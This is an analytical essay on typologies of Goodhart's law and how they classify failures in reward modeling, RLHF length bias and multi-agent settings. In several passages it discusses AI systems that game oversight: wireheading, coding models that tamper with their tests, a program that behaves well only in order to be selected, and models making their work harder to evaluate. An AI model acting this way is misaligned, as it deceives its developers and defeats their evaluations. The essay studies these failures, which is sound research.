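Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation (predicting within the observed range) and extrapolation (predicting beyond it). Garrabrant points out that if the goal and proxy are jointly normal, extremal Goodhart disappears and regressional Goodhart remains. When a reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart, he said no, but added that nobody can separate the two completely because regressional error is always present.

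This leaves open how to classify failures caused by other kinds of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the noise has heavier tails than the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative among the highest scores, even though the same process generates every option. This failure is regressional because the designer is selecting for noise. But if the designer assumed the noise was normal, the failure can also count as model insufficiency, the form of extremal Goodhart that comes from fitting too simple a relation.

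The label can also depend on how much data the designer has. In the earlier example where one option in 1,000 had an error of 100, a designer who had checked 100 options would probably not have seen such an error, so the failure would come from outside the range they had observed. A designer who had checked 100,000 options would have seen about 100 such errors and could allow for them.

Overfitting is another unclear case. Gao and colleagues describe it as a form of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of examples and the goal includes doing well on new ones. Garrabrant classifies many examples of overfitting as extremal. Yet he also suggests countering regressional Goodhart with a second proxy whose error is independent, such as by setting aside some data for testing.

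Suppose 1,000 programs answer 20 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The best will get about 17 right, but only about 10 out of another 20. The new questions are just like the old ones, so nothing has left the observed range, and the failure is regressional.

Garrabrant's label makes more sense for a program that has memorized the 20 answers. Ordinary programs don't get their scores by memorizing answers, so this one belongs to an unfamiliar region of possible programs, even though the questions are familiar. Held-out questions reveal both failures, so the fact that this remedy works does not show which label is right.

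Gao and colleagues describe observational overfitting, in which an agent relies on irrelevant details of what it observes, as closely related to causal Goodhart.

### Regressional and causal

Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart a generalization of regressional Goodhart. They say a causal failure occurs when a feature correlates with the goal but optimizing for the feature does not raise the goal. They treat independent noise as a special case, because noise correlates with the proxy but has no causal relation to the goal. Garrabrant instead separates the two variants by whether anyone intervenes.

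Both can be right, because Gao and colleagues classify what the proxy responds to, while Garrabrant classifies what the optimizer does. In the length example, the score responds to padding, which adds nothing to quality whether it is random or deliberate, so random padding is one kind of non-causal feature. But picking an existing 500-word answer gives an average quality of 1, while padding an average answer to 500 words gives 0. Only Garrabrant's definition separates these two cases, because the reward model is the same in both.

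Gao and colleagues' definition is useful to a developer who wants to repair the reward model, while Garrabrant's is more useful for choosing between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Extremal and causal

An intervention can push a system outside the observed range, in which case both the causal and extremal categories apply. Manheim gives the example of engineers who test so many rockets that the debris in space endangers later tests. The engineers meant only to compare designs, but their tests changed the conditions in which the rockets fly.

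Demski and Garrabrant have the same difficulty classifying wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of the source of its reward. It could be extremal, because typical actions don't interfere with the reward source, while the highest-scoring ones tend to. It could also be causal, because the intervention breaks the correlation between the reward and the behavior people want. They don't settle the question, and they say it may be neither.

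The result of Garrabrant's sampling test depends on how many of the high-reward actions are honest, as it does for coding models that exploit their tests. The failure is causal if most of the actions are honest, but is better labeled extremal if nearly all of them involve tampering.

### Adversarial and the other three

Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents cause Goodhart effects in any of the ways the other three variants describe. An agent can make the noise worse, create an extremal failure or intervene on a cause of the proxy. They describe the normal cobra effect, for instance, as a form of causal Goodhart. A failure can therefore be both adversarial and one of the other three types, because the adversarial category is defined by who causes the failure and the others by how it happens.

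In the length example, a freelance writer who charges by the word might pad an answer to 900 words. The failure would then also be adversarial, but the numbers in the table would stay the same.

The presence of another agent still matters because the agent can choose where the proxy fails. Garrabrant notes that manipulating a few cases with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating every case, so an adversary may exploit extremal Goodhart. An agent can also respond to remedies. For example, an employer can use a second test to identify applicants who were lucky on the first, but applicants who know about the second test can prepare to game both.

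The agent can come from within the search space itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently large and rich search space is bound to contain some options that act strategically. A developer who selects programs by their behavior in tests might pick one that behaves well only in order to be selected. This failure is adversarial, even though the developer only selected among programs.

### An attempt to classify one example

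*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the labels can be hard to apply. Its author had used the four variants to analyze agreement as a proxy for good reasoning. People who reason and communicate well can often resolve their disagreements, but people also agree for other reasons.

The author had particular trouble classifying an example about power. People tend to agree with their boss, so a well-meaning manager who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning may conclude that gaining power improves their own reasoning. The author first classified this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The author also invites readers to argue that it is extremal.

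Each label fits a different version of the story:

- If the manager only looks back at past conversations and trusts the ones with the most agreement, the effect of power is noise, and the failure is regressional.
- If the manager starts speaking more forcefully because it produces agreement, this is an intervention, and the failure is causal.
- If employees pretend to agree in order to get promoted, they have a goal of their own, and the failure is adversarial.
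- If the manager becomes the dictator of a small country, the failure is extremal. The author considers this the same type of error as ordinary power, but on a vastly larger scale.

One reader suggested that regressional and extremal Goodhart are mutually exclusive, because a regressional proxy fails as soon as someone optimizes it, while an extremal one works for a while. The reader's example of a regressional proxy was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their email until they set up a filter that deletes every incoming message.

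This failure is causal by Garrabrant's test, because someone who only picked days when the inbox happened to be empty would still tend to find days when the work was done. Regressional proxies also keep working under optimization, at least when the noise is normally distributed. One post and its comments are only weak evidence about how people use the taxonomy. A better test would be to have several people label the same cases independently and measure how often they agree.

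### Four separate questions

The boundary cases suggest that the variants describe different aspects of a failure, so one failure can have several labels. This is an inference, and Manheim and Garrabrant do not present their categories this way.

| Variant | Question |
|---|---|
| Regressional | How is the error distributed? |
| Extremal | Had the designer observed the region that optimization reached? |
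| Causal | Did someone set the proxy, or only select by it? |
| Adversarial | Is another optimizer present, with its own goal? |

Some of the earlier examples would then have these answers:

| Failure | Main source of error | Region observed? | Proxy set or selected? | Another optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer hires a lucky applicant | Luck | Yes | Selected | No |
| A policy pads an answer to 500 words | Padding | Yes | Set | No |
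| A policy pads an answer to 900 words | Padding and impatience | No | Set | No |
| A writer who charges by the word does the same | Padding and impatience | No | Set | Yes |
| A student reports the best of ten exam results | Luck | Yes | Selected | Yes |

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, also divides the causes along several lines, though not the same ones.

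On this reading, the regressional label is the least informative, because every inexact proxy has some error. The designer benefits more from knowing how large the errors are, how heavy their tails are and whether they depend on the goal.

The questions that distinguish the four categories are not completely independent. Agents who game a proxy often do so by intervening, and interventions often push a system into states unlike those observed before. Some of the questions also have more than two possible answers. Reinforcement learning, for example, falls somewhere between selecting for high values of a proxy and setting the proxy's value directly.

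### Choosing remedies when several labels apply

A developer who accepts that a problem can fit several categories will look for a second cause after dealing with the first. Suppose the developer in the length example treats the problem as purely extremal and collects labels on longer ordinary answers. The new reward model gives its highest score to answers of 700 words. A policy can still pad every answer to that length, which leaves average quality unchanged at about 0.

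Now suppose the developer treats the problem as purely causal and trains the reward model to ignore padding. The policy's answers become more informative, but also longer. The score keeps rising, but quality levels off at about 4 because, beyond 700 words, the readers' impatience cancels out the benefit of more information. The developer needs both remedies to get the best answers without a misleading score.

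Published corrections for length bias also address different parts of the problem. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small second model to predict the reward from length alone, then uses this prediction to remove the length bias. The reward model and the second model take turns training. Because the method does not assume a linear relation between length and reward, it can represent a relation that changes at great lengths, which a fixed penalty per word cannot do. But the fitted curve shows only how scores vary with length, so it cannot distinguish padding from informative content.

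Fein and colleagues come closer to the causal question. They compared a reward model's internal representations of concise and verbose correct answers to the same questions, and used the average difference as a direction that represents verbosity. Removing the component along that direction before the model calculated a score reduced the length bias in both the older and the newer models.

They also sort biases by how well this remedy works. It works on biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer, but largely fails on flattery and a preference for the style of particular language models. This division does not match the four variants, since length and flattery can both lead to causal failures. A developer who knows that a failure is causal therefore still can't tell whether a simple correction will be enough.

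The main drawback of using several labels is that each one requires a separate measurement. To check for an extremal failure, the developer needs quality ratings for unusually long answers. Checking for a causal failure is difficult because the developer has to change the length of an answer while keeping everything else the same.

The double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues can help with this, but shortening long answers can have a substantially different effect from lengthening short ones, so one measurement may not be enough. The method also measures only the effect on the proxy, so people still have to judge the rewritten answers.

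Even with only two possible answers to each of the four questions, there are 16 combinations, and testing for all of them would often waste effort. At 500 words, for example, labels on very long answers would not help, because the whole loss comes from noise and padding. A developer could start by checking whether the policy's outputs have left the range of the training data. For length, this requires only a word count.

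## Whether the list of four is complete

Garrabrant left room for more than four mechanisms. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls the single-agent part of the list complete but gives no argument. Completeness can be tested by checking whether any of the four definitions covers failures that seem to be missing. Most of these failures fit one of the definitions, and in those that don't, something other than the proxy has usually gone wrong.

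### Omitted features that compete for resources

A proxy may leave out things the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the omitted things compete with the measured ones for limited resources. In their model, a state of the world has several attributes. The goal V rises with each attribute, but the proxy U depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

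Their example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 for each measured attribute and 7 for each omitted one. If it raises the two measured attributes equally and lowers the other two equally, the results are as follows:

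| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy U | Goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

V peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value. V falls by 1.86 points as U gains its last 0.14. V would also end at 14.14 if the proxy counted any other two attributes.

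Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This may do little harm if the minimum is not very bad. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of V, the possible states that reach that level must form a compact set, meaning here that none of their attributes can rise or fall indefinitely. If this condition holds, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes V below any given level. If it doesn't hold, optimizing at least one incomplete proxy does not have this effect.

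Take two attributes, a and b, with a + b ≤ 0, and a proxy that counts only a. If V = a + b, the optimizer can trade b for a without limit while V stays at 0, so the condition fails. But if V = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and the same trade lowers V from −2 when both attributes are 0 to about −20 when a is 3 and b is −3. Diminishing returns are common, so the condition is plausible.

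Researchers disagree about where this failure belongs. Gao and colleagues compare it to extremal Goodhart. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a similar case, in which a coding agent under pressure to make a program fast writes code that nobody can maintain, and gives it as an example of regressional Goodhart. The extremal label fits Garrabrant's definitions better. A designer who had seen only the first three rows of the table would think that U and V always rise together, while one who knew the whole table could stop at a U of 10. Every possible state with a U of 14.14 has no diversity and no well-being, so sampling does not avoid the failure, which means it is not causal.

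The model also helps identify possible remedies, which the extremal label alone does not. If the system isn't allowed to change the omitted attributes, every gain in U is an equal gain in V. In the example, however, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system can't improve anything and V stays at 16.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that add most to V for the resources they use. At the start these are revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable and the designer stops, with a V of 20. This remedy assumes that the system lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without this assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately.

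Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict which qualities of a model's answers will suffer. The limited resource in this case is the model's effort. Each quality i has a true weight w, and a reward weight r if the evaluation covers it. The model acts as if the weight were

λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)w for one that it omits

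where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the model follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims. Dividing this by w gives the "distortion index".

Suppose that pleasantness, accuracy and openness about uncertainty each have a true weight of 1, and that λ is 0.5. The evaluation gives pleasantness a weight of 2 and accuracy 0.5, and omits openness. The indices are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model spends about 73 percent of its effort on being pleasant, 18 percent on accuracy and 8 percent on openness. The designer would want a third on each, and total quality is 9 percent below what that equal split would give.

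Wang and Huang state that the model puts too much effort into a quality if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This can't be right in general, because when effort is limited, only the relative sizes of the indices matter. For example, a quality with an index of 0.9 gets too much effort if all the others have 0.5. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests of the index to future work.

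### A correct reward that trains badly

A reward can rank the intended behavior highest and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a robot loses a point for every second in a room and gains 50 points for reaching the exit. If it walks off the edge of the floor, the attempt ends with no extra penalty. The best policy is to walk straight to the exit, which takes 10 seconds and scores 40. But an untrained robot that wanders for 100 seconds without finding the exit scores −100, so it may learn to walk off the edge at once and score 0.

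Stronger optimization would solve this problem, because a better optimizer would find the route that scores 40, whereas in Goodhart's law stronger optimization makes things worse. This counts against calling the case causal, even though walking off the edge raises the score without bringing the robot closer to the exit.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* studies a case in which a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The low variance of these scores gives training only a weak signal. The paper proves a lower limit on the time that reinforcement learning needs to raise V by a given amount. This limit scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit 10 times as long.

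To test this, the researchers squeezed the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, the squeezed scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. Over six passes through the training prompts, the policy improved more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, one of those models worked better than the unaltered gold reward. With longer training, V leveled off sooner under a less accurate model and sometimes fell.

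None of the four variants covers slow training with a perfectly accurate reward model, because the proxy U and the goal V never diverge. The training is slow because of how the training method uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Corrupted reports and mistaken labels

A corrupted report is a measurement that someone has altered. Reward tampering is one example, and the list already covers it as a causal case, or as an adversarial one if the agent has its own goal.

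Reports can mislead even if each of them is true. Manheim mentions people who manipulate a rating system by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews. Suppose that 60 customers would give a product five stars and 40 would give it one star, for an average of 3.4. If 30 of the unhappy customers stay silent, the average rises to 4.4. The seller has intervened on a step between the product's quality and its rating, so the failure is both causal and adversarial. These labels leave out the practical difficulty that the designer can't tell from the ratings that anything is wrong. Only a separate source, such as a survey of randomly chosen customers, would reveal the problem.

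Labels can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues leave this source of overoptimization out of their experiment, but their examples of it include a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The labels and the reward model are two proxies in a chain, and the four variants can describe failures in either one. If a labeler clicks the wrong button, the error is regressional. If labelers can check short programs but not long ones, the failure on long programs is extremal. The robotic hand is a causal failure, because it changed what the labelers saw without grasping the ball.

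The list does not cover a designer who has no settled goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's model assigns a number V(s) to every state. If people have contradictory wishes, or would change their minds after thinking longer, there may be no such number for the proxy to diverge from.

### Failures among several agents

Manheim describes five ways in which optimization can fail because of other agents:

- In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect.
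- In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- In adversarial optimization, an opponent looks for cases where the victim's model is wrong.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent supplies false data or hides true data.
- In goal co-option, an opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on, and changes its reward, its data or its output.

Manheim later summarized the paper as showing that all of these are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This is convincing for accidental steering. Suppose ten agents share a goal whose value equals their total effort up to 50, and the negative of that total above 50. If each contributes 4, the value is 40, and any one of them could safely increase its effort to 14 if the others stayed at 4. If all ten increase their effort to 6, the total is 60 and the value drops to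 −60. The failure is extremal because the system has entered a different regime, and the presence of other agents only explains how it crossed the boundary.

Adversarial optimization also fits. In one of Manheim's models, the opponent selects cases where the victim's measurements are noisiest, which makes regressional Goodhart worse.

Coordination failures fit the four variants less well. Suppose two research groups want the same discovery. Each has 10 units of money, and they divide some equipment in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half the equipment and keeps 9 units for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but keeps only 5 units. A group that treats its share of the equipment as a proxy for progress makes a causal Goodhart error, because bidding adds nothing to the total equipment.

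Agents can fail to coordinate even without a proxy. Manheim gives overfishing as an example of agents crossing a threshold they can't see. Suppose instead that every fleet can see the threshold and measures its own profit perfectly. The fleets may still destroy the fish stock, because none gains by holding back alone. No measure has failed, so this failure does not reduce to the single-agent list.

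One form of goal co-option doesn't fit the list either. If an opponent replaces the victim's output after the victim has chosen it, the proxy may have worked perfectly. This is a security breach that a better proxy would not prevent.

Manheim was cautious about the list of five. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he aimed for a list that was exhaustive and free of overlaps, but added that he was "not sure either is true." In the published paper, he calls the list "conceptually complete" but concedes that most of his examples involve only two parties, and that larger groups might fail in more specific ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real-world interactions between AI agents will soon increase, which may provide evidence on this, though it is very uncertain what those interactions will look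 like at scale.

### Krakovna and Kumar's gaps between specifications

Other researchers have sorted the same failures differently. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of Google DeepMind proposed a classification by the stage of development at which the error enters. They distinguish five descriptions of what a system should do:

- The ideal specification is what the designer wishes for.
- The model specification is the best approximation to it within a chosen formalism, such as reward functions over a given set of states.
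- The design specification is the objective that the designer actually states.
- The implementation specification is the code that runs.
- The revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behavior.

An error can enter between any description and the next:

| Gap | Example of an error | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism is too simple to express the goal exactly | Regressional |
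| Model to design | The designer states a worse objective than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent can overwrite its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The trained system pursues an objective of its own | Any of the four |

Krakovna and Kumar's examples of extremal Goodhart include a boat race and a broken vase. In the boat race, from the video game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing, which Maier and colleagues call the canonical illustration of such failures. In Krakovna and Kumar's analysis, following the course is a local maximum of U, so small changes in behavior lower the score. Circling is a higher maximum, in a region where the score no longer indicates progress in the race. They classify this as a change of regime.

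In the vase example, the reward ignores whether the agent breaks a vase. If a robot earns points only for crossing a room, it can get the highest score whether it walks around the vase or knocks it over. The intended behavior gets the top score, but so do many bad ones. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as model insufficiency. An indifferent robot might leave the vase intact by luck. If going around took longer and the robot lost points for time, it would have a reason to break the vase, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

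Krakovna and Kumar are unsure whether the model specification in their mapping separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poorly chosen formalism can cause systematic errors as well as small inaccuracies. They also find no clear place in the mapping for adversarial Goodhart, since an adversary can exploit a difference at any stage.

The mapping can also conflict with Garrabrant's test when a reward model gives high scores to padded answers. If the reward model runs exactly as its developers intended, the error lies between model and design, and the mapping classes the failure as extremal. But if the answers are of ordinary length, the failure is causal by Garrabrant's test. The mapping therefore in effect limits causal Goodhart to tampering.

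### Convergence Analysis's typology of mistaken beliefs

A typology from the research group Convergence Analysis, which Mateusz wrote up, starts from the designer's beliefs. It assumes that the designer has a causal model connecting an intervention to the goal and the goal to its measurement. The designer can be mistaken about three parts of this model:

- the structure, meaning which variables affect which others
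- the functions, meaning how strongly and in what form they do so
- the randomness, meaning how the unexplained part of each variable is distributed

The typology also classifies failures by why the belief was wrong. In a learning failure, it was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right when the designer formed it, but the world has since changed. In a non-interference failure, it was right until the designer's own action made it wrong.

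The two questions give nine cells. Here each has an example from reward modeling, some of them hypothetical:

| | Learning | Transfer | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The reward model treats length as a cause of quality, when informativeness causes both | Passing a test required solving the problem, until the answers leaked into the training data | Training teaches the policy to alter its tests, which opens a new route to the reward |
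| Function | Developers fit a straight line to an effect that levels off | A reward model that ranks 76 percent of dataset pairs correctly manages only 59 percent on a new policy's answers | Training lengthens answers beyond the point where extra length helps |
| Randomness | Labels always name a winner, so they hide how close each comparison was | New labelers disagree more often than the old ones did | The policy's answers become harder to judge, so the labels become noisier |

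The last cell resembles a conjecture by Wang and Huang, which they have only partly proved. They suggest that above some level of capability, a model will benefit from making its work harder to evaluate, and that further increases in capability could then leave the designer worse off.

In this scheme, Mateusz classes causal Goodhart as an error of structure, extremal Goodhart as a special case of an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart as the result of a change in the environment since the designer learned about it. Mateusz does not count regressional Goodhart as an error of randomness. In Mateusz's version of regressional Goodhart, the intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the goal. This doesn't describe an employer who hires an applicant with a lucky test score, because hiring someone does not change a score from the week before.

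Mateusz presents the typology as complete, reasoning that a designer who knew all the relevant facts could work out the best action. A causal model consists only of structure, functions and randomness, so any mistake in it must concern one of these. The definition of a Goodhart failure excludes failures without a mistaken belief, because it requires that the result fall short of the designer's expectations and that the designer, on learning this, see that another action would have been better.

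Several of the earlier examples fall outside this definition:

- A designer who knows the shrinkage formula picks the best of 1,000 options, expects a V of 2.29 and gets 2.29 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant would still call this regressional, because a perfect proxy would have given 3.24.
- A planner foresees exactly how windmills will slow the wind and builds them anyway, which Manheim and Garrabrant would still call causal.
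- The developers of a recommender system know that community well-being matters but have no way to measure it.
- Every fishing fleet understands that the fish are disappearing, and none gains by stopping alone.

In the last two examples, people lack a measuring instrument or an agreement, and better beliefs would not supply either. Mateusz allows for one other cause, a lack of computing power, but treats it as a form of ignorance.

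The columns also overlap. Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, an intervention can't break a correct causal model. If it seems to, the model must have left something out. Every non-interference failure is therefore also a learning failure about a larger model. The non-interference column is still useful because it reminds designers to ask what their own actions will change.

### Prediction, explanation and repair

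Each scheme classifies a padded answer differently and suggests a different repair:

| Scheme | Classification of a padded answer | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Four variants | Causal, and also extremal if it is unusually long | Train on counterfactual pairs, and label long answers |
| Specification gaps | An error between model and design | Take the proxy less literally, for example with a quantilizer |
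| Mistaken beliefs | An error of structure, from a learning failure | Find out whether length affects quality |

The four variants lead to the most specific advice here. A quantilizer would not help much if padding is already common in the starting policy's answers. Finding out whether length affects quality is sensible, but it doesn't show the developer how to change the reward model. Manheim's post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* notes that an error of structure can also lead to a regressional or extremal failure. Those failures need other remedies.

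The typology is better for explaining a failure after the event, because it identifies why the designer was wrong. If a reward model suddenly becomes less accurate because the users have changed, the developer needs new data, and may need it only once. If training the policy caused the drop in accuracy, the problem will return in every round. Krakovna and Kumar's scheme is better for showing who should act. Whoever writes the reward should fix an error between model and design, while the engineers who protect the code should fix one between design and implementation.

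None of the three schemes predicts how large a loss will be. A reader of Mateusz's post described new language models that improve on a benchmark published before their training but not on one published later, and asked whether the typology could explain why larger models might generalize better to future benchmarks. The typology could classify the first case as a failure of transfer, but would not show how much of the improvement was real or why a larger model would do better. Quantitative predictions need further assumptions, such as how heavy the tails of the error are or which attributes share a budget. Classes based on outcomes, such as those in *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi), separate cases where optimizing the proxy helps from cases where it does harm, but a developer who knows only that V will fall still has to find out why before choosing a remedy.
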